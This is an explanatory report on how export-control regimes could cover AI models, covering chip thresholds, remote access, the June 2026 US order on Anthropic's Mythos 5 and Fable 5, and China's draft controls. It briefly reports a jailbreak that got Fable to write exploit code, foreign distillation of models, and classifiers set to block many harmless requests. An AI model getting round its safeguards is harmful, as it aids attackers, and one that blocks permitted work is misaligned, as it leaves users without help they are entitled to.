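# Voluntary export controls on AI models defined by capability thresholds

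## What export controls are and how voluntary regimes work

An export control is a national rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends a listed item abroad or passes it to a foreigner. Governments use these rules to keep weapons and dual-use items from buyers they distrust. Dual-use items are civilian goods, software and know-how that also have a military or otherwise dangerous use. One country's refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another, so since the 1970s supplier states have met in groups, known as export control regimes, to agree on what each of them will license. Members make a political rather than a treaty commitment to apply common lists, and each does so through its own law.

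States that supply advanced AI models could similarly agree to require a license for the export of any model whose tested performance at a dangerous task, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, passes a stated level. No group of states has done so as of December 2026. The drafters of such an agreement would probably borrow many of its rules and procedures from the existing system, which governments designed for machine tools, chemicals and missiles.

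### One export, from list to licence

A control list is a long technical catalogue. The European Union's list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, each divided into coded entries. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives the example of code 6A001, which covers certain acoustic systems. A typical entry describes an item by properties an engineer can measure.

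Suppose a European firm wants to sell a data-centre chip to a customer outside the EU. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) sets out the relevant entries, which use two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures the chip's peak computing power. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip that carry logic circuits built with advanced transistors. Any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more is on the list. Since 20 November 2026, a data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 is also listed if its performance density is at least 5.92. If the firm's chip has a TPP of 2,400 and the relevant area is 400 square millimetres, its density is 6.0 and the firm needs a licence. If the same computing power were spread over 420 square millimetres, the density would be 5.7 and the new entry would not apply.

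Comparing a product with the list in this way is called classification, and the exporter has to do it before any official sees the case. *The UK military list of items that require export authorisation* (2013), a guide the British government still updates, states that companies are responsible for checking the latest version of the list.

The comparison is harder for software. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has examined how the existing rules might apply to AI. Software needs a licence if an entry describes it directly, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. "Technology", meaning specific information such as blueprints, formulae or models, needs a licence only if it is "required" to reach the performance that put the item on the list. A trained AI model could count as either. Brockmann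 notes that some states read these phrases strictly and others leniently. A basic learning algorithm has so many applications that it would seldom meet the "required" test. A model trained on data that an arms manufacturer collected and labelled for one weapon system is much more likely to meet it. Existing entries are therefore less likely to cover a model the more general it is, which is a problem for a government worried about a general-purpose model that is also good at something dangerous.

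Once the firm has established that its chip is on the list, it applies for a licence. In the EU it applies to the authorities of its member state, since the European Commission maintains the list but grants no licences. Officials consider the buyer, the destination, the declared use and the chance that the goods will end up with someone else, and then approve or refuse. The review policy they follow matters as much as the list, so two countries with identical lists can export quite different things. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs American dual-use controls, issued a *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a licence, but an applicant now had a fair prospect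 of getting one.

A listed item may need a licence for some destinations but not others. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for specific advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a heightened risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

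Items that appear on no control list can still need a licence under a catch-all control, which is based on how the item will be used. According to SIPRI, catch-alls apply to unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. A catch-all could already stop a company from sending an AI model to a known weapons programme.

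The weakness of end-use controls is that somebody has to know the end use. The American chip rule of November 2026, which attaches an end-use condition to items already on the list, shows how far a government may go to deal with this. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will serve a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. If the data centre declines to supply the information needed to check this, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. This presumption works on a supplier with a handful of large customers. It would work much less well on a developer whose model has millions of users, and hardly at all on one that has put its model online for anyone to download.

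Unlike chips, models also do not pass through customs. Their transfer is nearly always intangible, as Brockmann points out, so enforcement has to rely on audits and digital forensics.

### What a regime adds

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, is the voluntary regime whose subject is closest to AI. According to its *About Us* page, an Experts Group prepares changes to the control lists, and a plenary of all members adopts them by consensus. The plenary normally meets each December in Vienna. A small secretariat supports the meetings, and the deliberations are confidential.

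The plenary's decisions have no legal force until each member writes them into national law. The 2025 plenary closed on 4 December. The European Commission adopted the corresponding changes to the EU list on 14 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The new list took effect on 20 November, nearly a year after the plenary. Norway, which copies the EU list into its own regulation, follows later still. Such a delay is a serious handicap for controls on AI models, which developers replace every few months, though it matters little for ceramic composites.

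Every six months, members also tell each other about their arms transfers to countries outside the arrangement and about the sales of certain dual-use items that they have approved or refused. A government that receives a suspicious order can then learn whether another member has already refused a similar buyer.

A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can approve a sale that another member has refused, which people in the field call undercutting. The founding text, which the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) adopted at its July plenary, makes every decision to transfer or deny an item "the sole responsibility of each Participating State" and contains no veto. The arrangement's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), was stricter. The United States and its allies used COCOM to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and a single member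 could block another's export. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The new arrangement was to include Russia and other former targets of the embargo, and members would no longer have a veto over one another's exports.

Members of a regime of this kind share a definition of what is sensitive and some knowledge of one another's decisions, but not a common export policy. A description published by the WTO calls Wassenaar's decisions "politically binding", which means that a member that ignores them harms its reputation and its partners' trust but cannot be taken to court.

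### The four regimes

Most of what the EU and many other governments control comes from the lists of four such groups and from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the oldest of these regimes. Supplier states began it in 1974, after India tested a nuclear explosive made using a reactor it had received for peaceful purposes. The group covers nuclear material, reactors and related equipment, and dual-use goods that could serve a weapons programme. Its 48 members include the United States, Russia and China.

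The Australia Group began in 1985, when Australia brought together countries alarmed by Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran. Its lists cover the ingredients of chemical weapons, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the equipment for making them. Its members are 42 states and the European Union, but not Russia or China.

Seven Western industrial powers founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia. Its strictest controls apply to rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. That rule is a useful precedent for AI because it controls systems based on what they can do, regardless of how they were built.

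The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 members and has 42 today. It has one list for conventional weapons and another for dual-use goods and technologies, including electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. Its members include Russia and India but not China, the main source of advanced AI models outside the United States.

### Two meanings of "voluntary"

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation in Washington, describes Wassenaar as a "voluntary multilateral export control regime". It is voluntary for states, which join and comply without a treaty that obliges them to. But once a regime's list has passed into national law, a company that ships a listed item without the necessary licence breaks that law. The regulation containing the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) is "binding in its entirety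 and directly applicable in all Member States", although much of the list began as a political understanding among diplomats.

In discussions of AI, "voluntary" more often describes the actions of companies than those of states. A developer may let a government institute test a model before release, or promise to hold back a model that proves too dangerous, when no statute requires either. A state could have such arrangements with companies without taking part in an export regime, or the reverse. However, an official who has to decide whether a model passes a capability threshold needs test results, and if the law does not let the government demand access to the model, those results depend on the developer's cooperation. A regime that is voluntary for states may then also depend on companies' goodwill, which is a much weaker basis.

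### Weights, compute and thresholds

The AI models at issue consist mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a model's weights and compatible software can run, alter and share the model. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, even though the computing needed to produce it may have been very expensive. Engineers measure that computing as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP).

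Developers distribute models in two main ways, and export controls affect them very differently. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. After that, the developer has no buyers to check and cannot recall the copies, and control lists generally exempt software and information already in the public domain. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers remote access, which means they send requests and receive answers over the internet.

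Remote access to an AI model may not legally count as an export. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long held that a company exports nothing when it hosts software on an American server for foreign users, so long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reading, a foreigner who queries a closed American model receives no export. The American rule of November 2026 uses "remote access" differently, to mean renting the computing power of chips in somebody else's data centre. A customer who rents chips can train or run their own model on them, while a customer with remote access to a model gets only its output.

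A control list entry for models would need a line above which a model requires a licence. A capability threshold sets that line by tested performance on a dangerous task. For instance, a model might need a licence once it can complete a given share of a set of simulated network break-ins without human help. A proxy threshold uses something easier to measure that tends to rise with capability, such as training compute or the number of weights. The best-known proxy threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI introduced it as the level above which developers had to report to the government. An American export rule of January 2025, summarised in the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, adopted the same figure for model weights.

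Most existing entries are easy for a licensing officer to apply. A chip's TPP follows from its design, so two competent engineers will calculate the same number. Training compute is similar, since a developer can count it from its own records. Capability test results are less consistent because they depend on which tasks the testers choose and on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out the model's best performance. A careless test may pass a model that a thorough one would have caught. However, the capability is what governments fear, and training compute is only a rough sign of it.

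### The position in December 2026

No multilateral regime lists AI models by capability. The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list has nine categories, none of them for AI. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names changes concerning lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but does not mention models. The next regular plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026.

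States impatient with the consensus rule have not introduced controls based on a model's general capability either. After reports that Russia was blocking controls on emerging technologies within Wassenaar, the EU's member states agreed among themselves to control further items, and the Commission added these to the EU list in 2025 and 2026. The additions cover quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A model could still need a licence as software "specially designed" for a listed weapon or machine, or under a catch-all control, but neither test depends on the model's general capability.

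National law adds little. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the United States has removed its only list entry for model weights. China's controls on models are still a draft. Brockmann has suggested new Wassenaar or EU entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, and technical parameters that would make models easier to classify. Such entries would sort AI by application, which suits the present lists well, but they would miss a general-purpose model that can perform a dangerous task it wasn't designed for.

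## Deciding what is controlled and what counts as an export

Drafters have to decide what requires a licence before they can set a threshold. A control on an advanced model could cover its weights, the code and skill that produced them, or the service that people use through a website, and the choice determines who has to apply for a licence. In June 2026 the American government restricted two models in terms so broad that their developer shut them off for every user worldwide.

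### What a recipient gains

A model's weights are the obvious thing to control, since anyone who receives them can train away its safeguards and no longer depends on the supplier. Transferring them means copying a very large file, which a developer can log and an auditor can look for afterwards. Controlling these transfers would be a fairly small burden on closed developers, who seldom give weights to anyone outside the company. For an open-weight developer, it could amount to a ban on publishing, because the developer cannot name in a licence everyone who will download the file.

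Export controls on model weights can affect even closed developers, because they employ foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights the cleanest fit for American export law, but warns that controlling them would also restrict access by employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Those employees may include the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

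Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A late checkpoint can do nearly everything the finished model can, and it often lacks the final training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. An entry that covered only finished models would leave out a checkpoint saved the day before training ended. Including checkpoints would affect little trade, because hardly anyone sells unfinished models. But developers do not run a full set of dangerous-capability tests on every checkpoint, so an exporter may not know whether a particular one meets the capability threshold.

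Source code, the programs that train and run a model, is much less useful to a recipient who lacks the data and chips. SIPRI notes that the basic algorithms are usually open source and that AI researchers share them widely. A licence requirement for code would therefore burden everyday collaboration while improving security only modestly.

Know-how may be worth more than the code, because an engineer who knows which training methods failed can save a rival months of work. The Wassenaar definition of technology includes "technical assistance" as well as documents, so existing regimes can cover know-how in principle. But people share it in conversation or take it with them when they change jobs, and officials have little chance of noticing. The main drawback of a strict control would be that companies hire fewer foreigners.

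With remote access, the provider keeps the model and can monitor its use, refuse requests and close accounts. This is a large advantage over releasing weights, though it matters less for some dangers, such as network intrusion, where an attacker no longer needs the model after obtaining working attack code. The provider can see every request, but the government sees only what the provider reports. Companies also ordinarily sell closed models through remote access, so restricting it is the most expensive control.

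A narrower control could apply to individual outputs, such as working attack code, and leave other uses of the model unrestricted. Someone would then have to classify each answer as the model produces it. Developers already do something similar with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Criminal penalties for missing a controlled output would push suppliers to block much more.

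### "Software" and "technology" on the existing lists

Without a new entry on the control list, officials have to fit models into the existing tests for "specially designed" software and "required" technology. Both tests start from another item on the list. For a general-purpose model, officials first have to choose that item, and a great many items could qualify.

American controls cover some software for conducting cyberattacks, so a model that can write code for breaking into networks might count as technology for developing that software. But skilled programmers write such software without the model, which makes it hard to call the model "required". Governments worry that the model makes the work faster and opens it to people with less skill, and the "required" test measures neither effect.

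"Specially designed" fails for a different reason. It depends on what the developer set out to make. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development, from the developer's goals to how it selected and labelled the training data. That method suits a model with a narrow use, but a developer that trained on a broad mixture of text and code would leave few such signs, even if the model turned out to be very good at attacking networks. Brockmann concedes that products designed for many uses may still end up in sensitive military systems.

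If the tests were read more loosely, so that a model only had to help with a listed item, almost every capable model would need a licence. Brockmann warns that controls on all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Some companies and researchers might not realise that they were exporters. Drafters can avoid both tests by listing models as items in their own right, with technical parameters, as the EU does for chips. They then have to find those parameters, which the American government tried to do without.

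### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

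On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's requirement that, until further notice, the company obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases to foreigners inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

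The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains, but those concerned particular customers in China, and no earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

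Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second is a provision of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that lets the agency require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but they found no precedent for using it to justify a requirement that applied to every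 country and every use.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but a licensing authority ought to make this kind of comparison before it acts, because restricting one model denies a foreign attacker very little if rival models do as well at the task.

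Lutnick's letter named two models but did not specify a level of capability, so other developers could not tell whether their own models might be next. Four members of Congress from both parties raised this on 18 June, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria the department had applied, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether it had tested all the models against the same standard. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

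The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. So for four days selected institutions could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable 5. Both versions rest on one underlying model, so the order makes little sense as a control on weights, and in effect the department was deciding who could use the model and with which safeguards.

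On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

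The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process (S&P Global, 2026). An official applying the June decision to a third model would still have had no published standard to work from.

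### Is an answer from a model an export?

Much of the legal dispute concerned the word "release". Under the EAR, a company makes a deemed export when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case that using a model is not a deemed export. The user types a request and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that potential access alone is not a release.

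BIS's opinions on hosted software from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support this reading, and all three were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote in June. Many members of Congress seem to have understood the law in the same way, since in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. BIS had argued for the bill, as WilmerHale points out, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The bill has not become law.

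The government never had to defend its position in court. If it had, it would probably have cited distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model gains part of the original's ability, so heavy remote use can give someone some of what they would get by stealing the weights. Anthropic would have had difficulty dismissing this danger, because it had itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted capabilities from its models this way.

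The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A determined engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that a model's answers should likewise not count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation.

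This argument is good but limited. The exclusion of object code concerns foreigners inside the United States, but the June order also covered customers abroad. For those customers, the older advice on remote software is the better argument.

Distillation is a weak reason for an order this broad. It takes far more queries than an ordinary customer ever makes, so it might justify limits on bulk use or checks on customers who open many accounts, but it is little reason to cut off a single programmer in Canada.

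Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that each answer is itself an export. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building attack software might qualify. The provider clearly releases each answer to the user, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. Under this theory, the "required" test would also apply again, this time to each answer separately.

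Other branches of law apply to services more easily. US Treasury sanctions on Russia, for example, already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. If a government used sanctions law to control models, the same exemption would apply.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, and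 no court ruled on whether remote access to a model is an export.

The text of an arrangement among several states should expressly include or exclude remote access. If it relies on the word "export" alone, one member might read it as BIS did in 2014 and another as Lutnick did in 2026, and a buyer refused access in one country would subscribe in the other.

### The Chinese draft: where the copy sits

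On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The restricted items include the weights and source code of models that exceed certain thresholds. Deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that access through websites, apps, online software services and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's own software send requests to a model, would not count as an export.

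Under the draft, a developer in Hangzhou can serve customers in Brazil from servers in China without exporting its model, but installing the model in a data centre in São Paulo counts as an export, even though customers may notice only faster replies. If the Chinese provider owns the overseas servers, the export could qualify for automatic licensing and go ahead once the company has registered it. This leniency is reasonable because the provider still controls the copy. If a foreign cloud company hosts the model on its own machines, that company possesses the weights, and the developer would presumably need an ordinary licence unless the weights were already public.

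The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This exemption does not apply to new weights that a company is about to publish, because they are not yet public. The commerce ministry has promised automatic licensing for open-source development, so it would know about such a release in advance but would not necessarily try to stop it. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that joint research using overseas resources would also be licensed automatically. The draft treats a few items more strictly. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports that it would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on the most sensitive national data.

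Some transfers count as exports even though no file moves. A control that covered only copying, for example, would miss a foreign takeover of the company that holds the files. Under interim rules that took effect on the day of the announcement, a Chinese company must register before it assigns ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user, or lets a foreign entity become its owner or actual controller. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads these triggers as a test of what the ministry will eventually treat as an AI export.

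The Chinese rule is easier to apply than the American order of June, because a developer knows where its servers are and doesn't have to establish each user's nationality. But the draft is better at keeping the technology under Chinese control than at preventing its misuse. The commerce ministry justifies the controls partly by the danger of AI that writes malicious code on its own. A foreign attacker could still ask a covered model for such code through an app, and only the developer's own safeguards would prevent the model from providing it. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, but the October draft contains no such limits.

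### The American rule on rented chips

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is about access to chips, but BIS faced much the same problem as with models. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that they could apparently rent time on the chips in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries, where a data centre industry grew up to serve these companies. BIS had earlier advised that a company renting out computing capacity was outside the EAR because it shipped nothing to the user.

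BIS dealt with this by controlling the hardware, so the chip supplier needs the licence. The requirement applies once a data centre provides more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (the sum of the chips' TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 units per chip.

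The limit applies to linked data centres as if they were one, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several sites. If a data centre starts renting more computing than the limit allows to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs its own authorisation. Operators that provided such services before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the parties report it to BIS.

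BIS's authority to do all this is open to question, since the Remote Access Security Act has still not passed. WilmerHale describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's power under the 2018 act. BIS maintains that part of the rule is not new, because an existing control on chips "for an entity" based in China already covers any data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It has advised companies that broke that requirement to report themselves, though many had probably relied on the earlier guidance.

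The rule removes the list entry for model weights but still reaches some supply of models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a passage in the preamble about customers based outside restricted countries. A data centre's service to such a customer can count if the customer trains "super intelligence" models for a Chinese company or provides them to one. "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI in general. Read literally, the passage could cover a European firm that rents American chips in Malaysia and sells a Chinese client access to an ordinary chatbot, if the computing involved is above the limit. The firm would be affected because of the hardware it uses, regardless of how capable its model was.

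The useful part of the rule for an arrangement on models is that it controls access through conditions on exporting something else. BIS had taken a similar step in January 2026, when its new policy on chips for China, set out in the Federal Register, required recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Members could likewise license a developer to place a controlled model in a foreign data centre on condition that it checks large customers and watches for distillation. A limit on volume would leave most users unaffected, unlike the June order. However, this method works only if something crosses a border. If a developer serves foreign customers entirely from servers at home, it exports no weights, so a government has no export to attach the condition to. A member that wanted to control that access would probably need new legislation.

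## Choosing a measure: training compute, model size, ranking or tested capability

Drafters who list AI models as items in their own right can choose from four measures for the technical parameter: training compute, model size (the number of weights, also called parameters), position in a public ranking, and tested capability.

A good measure would closely track how dangerous a model is, and an official or another member state could check it easily. Developers need to know the result before training ends, because they have to decide early which foreign staff and data centres may handle the weights. The measure should also be hard to evade and acceptable to other states. None of the four measures does well on all these criteria. The American and Chinese governments have each drafted thresholds for models, and both used 10^26 operations.

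### The American entry, 2025 to 2026

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the American control list. The entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them.

BIS chose compute because research had found that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it. Developers also decide how much compute to use before they start training, so they would know in advance whether the entry would cover a model. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" and claimed only that more compute goes with better performance when the architecture, the design of the model's internal calculations, stays the same. It also promised to consider better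 measures as they appeared.

BIS chose the figure of 10^26 mostly because of the state of the market. Models trained with less compute were already stored around the world, and foreign suppliers offered similar ones, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts forecast that the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The preamble gives no test results showing that models above the line could do something dangerous that models below it could not.

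A technical note explained how to count the operations used in training. In a simple model with N parameters, passing one piece of training data forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The count included fine-tuning and any other later training, but not collecting and selecting the data.

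The note was also meant to stop developers from keeping compute out of the count by spending it on another model. A developer can train a large model, then use its output to train a smaller model that inherits much of the large model's ability. Under the entry, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too.

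Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a large closed model, then 3 × 10^25 to train a small model, mostly on text the large one generated. The rule adds the two figures, so the small model counts as at least 1.2 × 10^26 operations and needs a licence. The large model is probably more capable, but it falls below the threshold, so the company can export it without a licence. The rule would have been even harder to apply to a developer that bought its text from a rival's closed model, since the developer would not know how much compute the rival had used.

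The preamble contradicts itself on licensing policy. In one passage, BIS presumes denial for every application to export these weights. A later passage limits the presumption of denial to destinations outside a list of 19 and applies a presumption of approval to those on it. The list consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Under the binding regulatory text, BIS presumes denial for end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the listed places, and there is no mention of approval.

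Companies from the listed places would seldom have needed to apply for a licence anyway. An exception let them receive controlled weights and store them in most of the world if the storage site met certain security standards. The exception did not apply in Macau, China or the other countries under an American arms embargo. A German firm could have run a controlled model in Singapore without a licence. Poland, however, was one of the 17 EU members, out of 27, that were not on the list, so a Polish firm would probably have been refused a licence even for a data centre in Warsaw.

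BIS never enforced the entry. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials that week not to apply the rule while the bureau prepared to withdraw it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes strong opposition from more than 100 countries, which resented being sorted into tiers, and from chipmakers, who feared the rule would drive customers to China. A European Commission spokesman complained that it would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". None of these complaints was about measuring models by training compute.

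The American chip rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 formally ended entry 4E091. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). Holland & Knight lists the entry among the provisions removed, along with a companion rule that had extended it to models trained abroad on controlled chips. The entry had been in the regulations for 22 months, but no company had to apply for a licence under it. Its wording is therefore useful to a drafter, but there is no experience from it of how a compute threshold works in practice.

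### The Chinese draft of October 2026

China's draft uses the same compute figure alongside two other tests. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has reached a "global leading" level of capability. A note defines that level as ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, confirms in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that meeting any one of the three tests is enough. Core technology includes weights, source code, key checkpoints, the model's architecture and methods for making training and use more efficient.

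The compute test would cover no Chinese model at present. As of 20 October, the largest Chinese training runs had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. Chinese developers are short of chips, and many have responded by building very large models that use only a small part of their network at a time. The size test suits such models better and covers four of them: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have no model above the threshold of 2 trillion parameters, but each has one near or above 1 trillion and could well exceed the threshold with its next release. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, The Straits Times reported.

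The same newspaper describes the size test as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat this as a separate test, under which a model trained on important data would need a licence whatever its size. The exceptions would be if the data were lawfully available to the public, or if they made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer met further conditions, including that the model's answers do not reproduce the data. This test protects secrets in the training material, and it would be of little use in an arrangement that restricts models because of what they can do.

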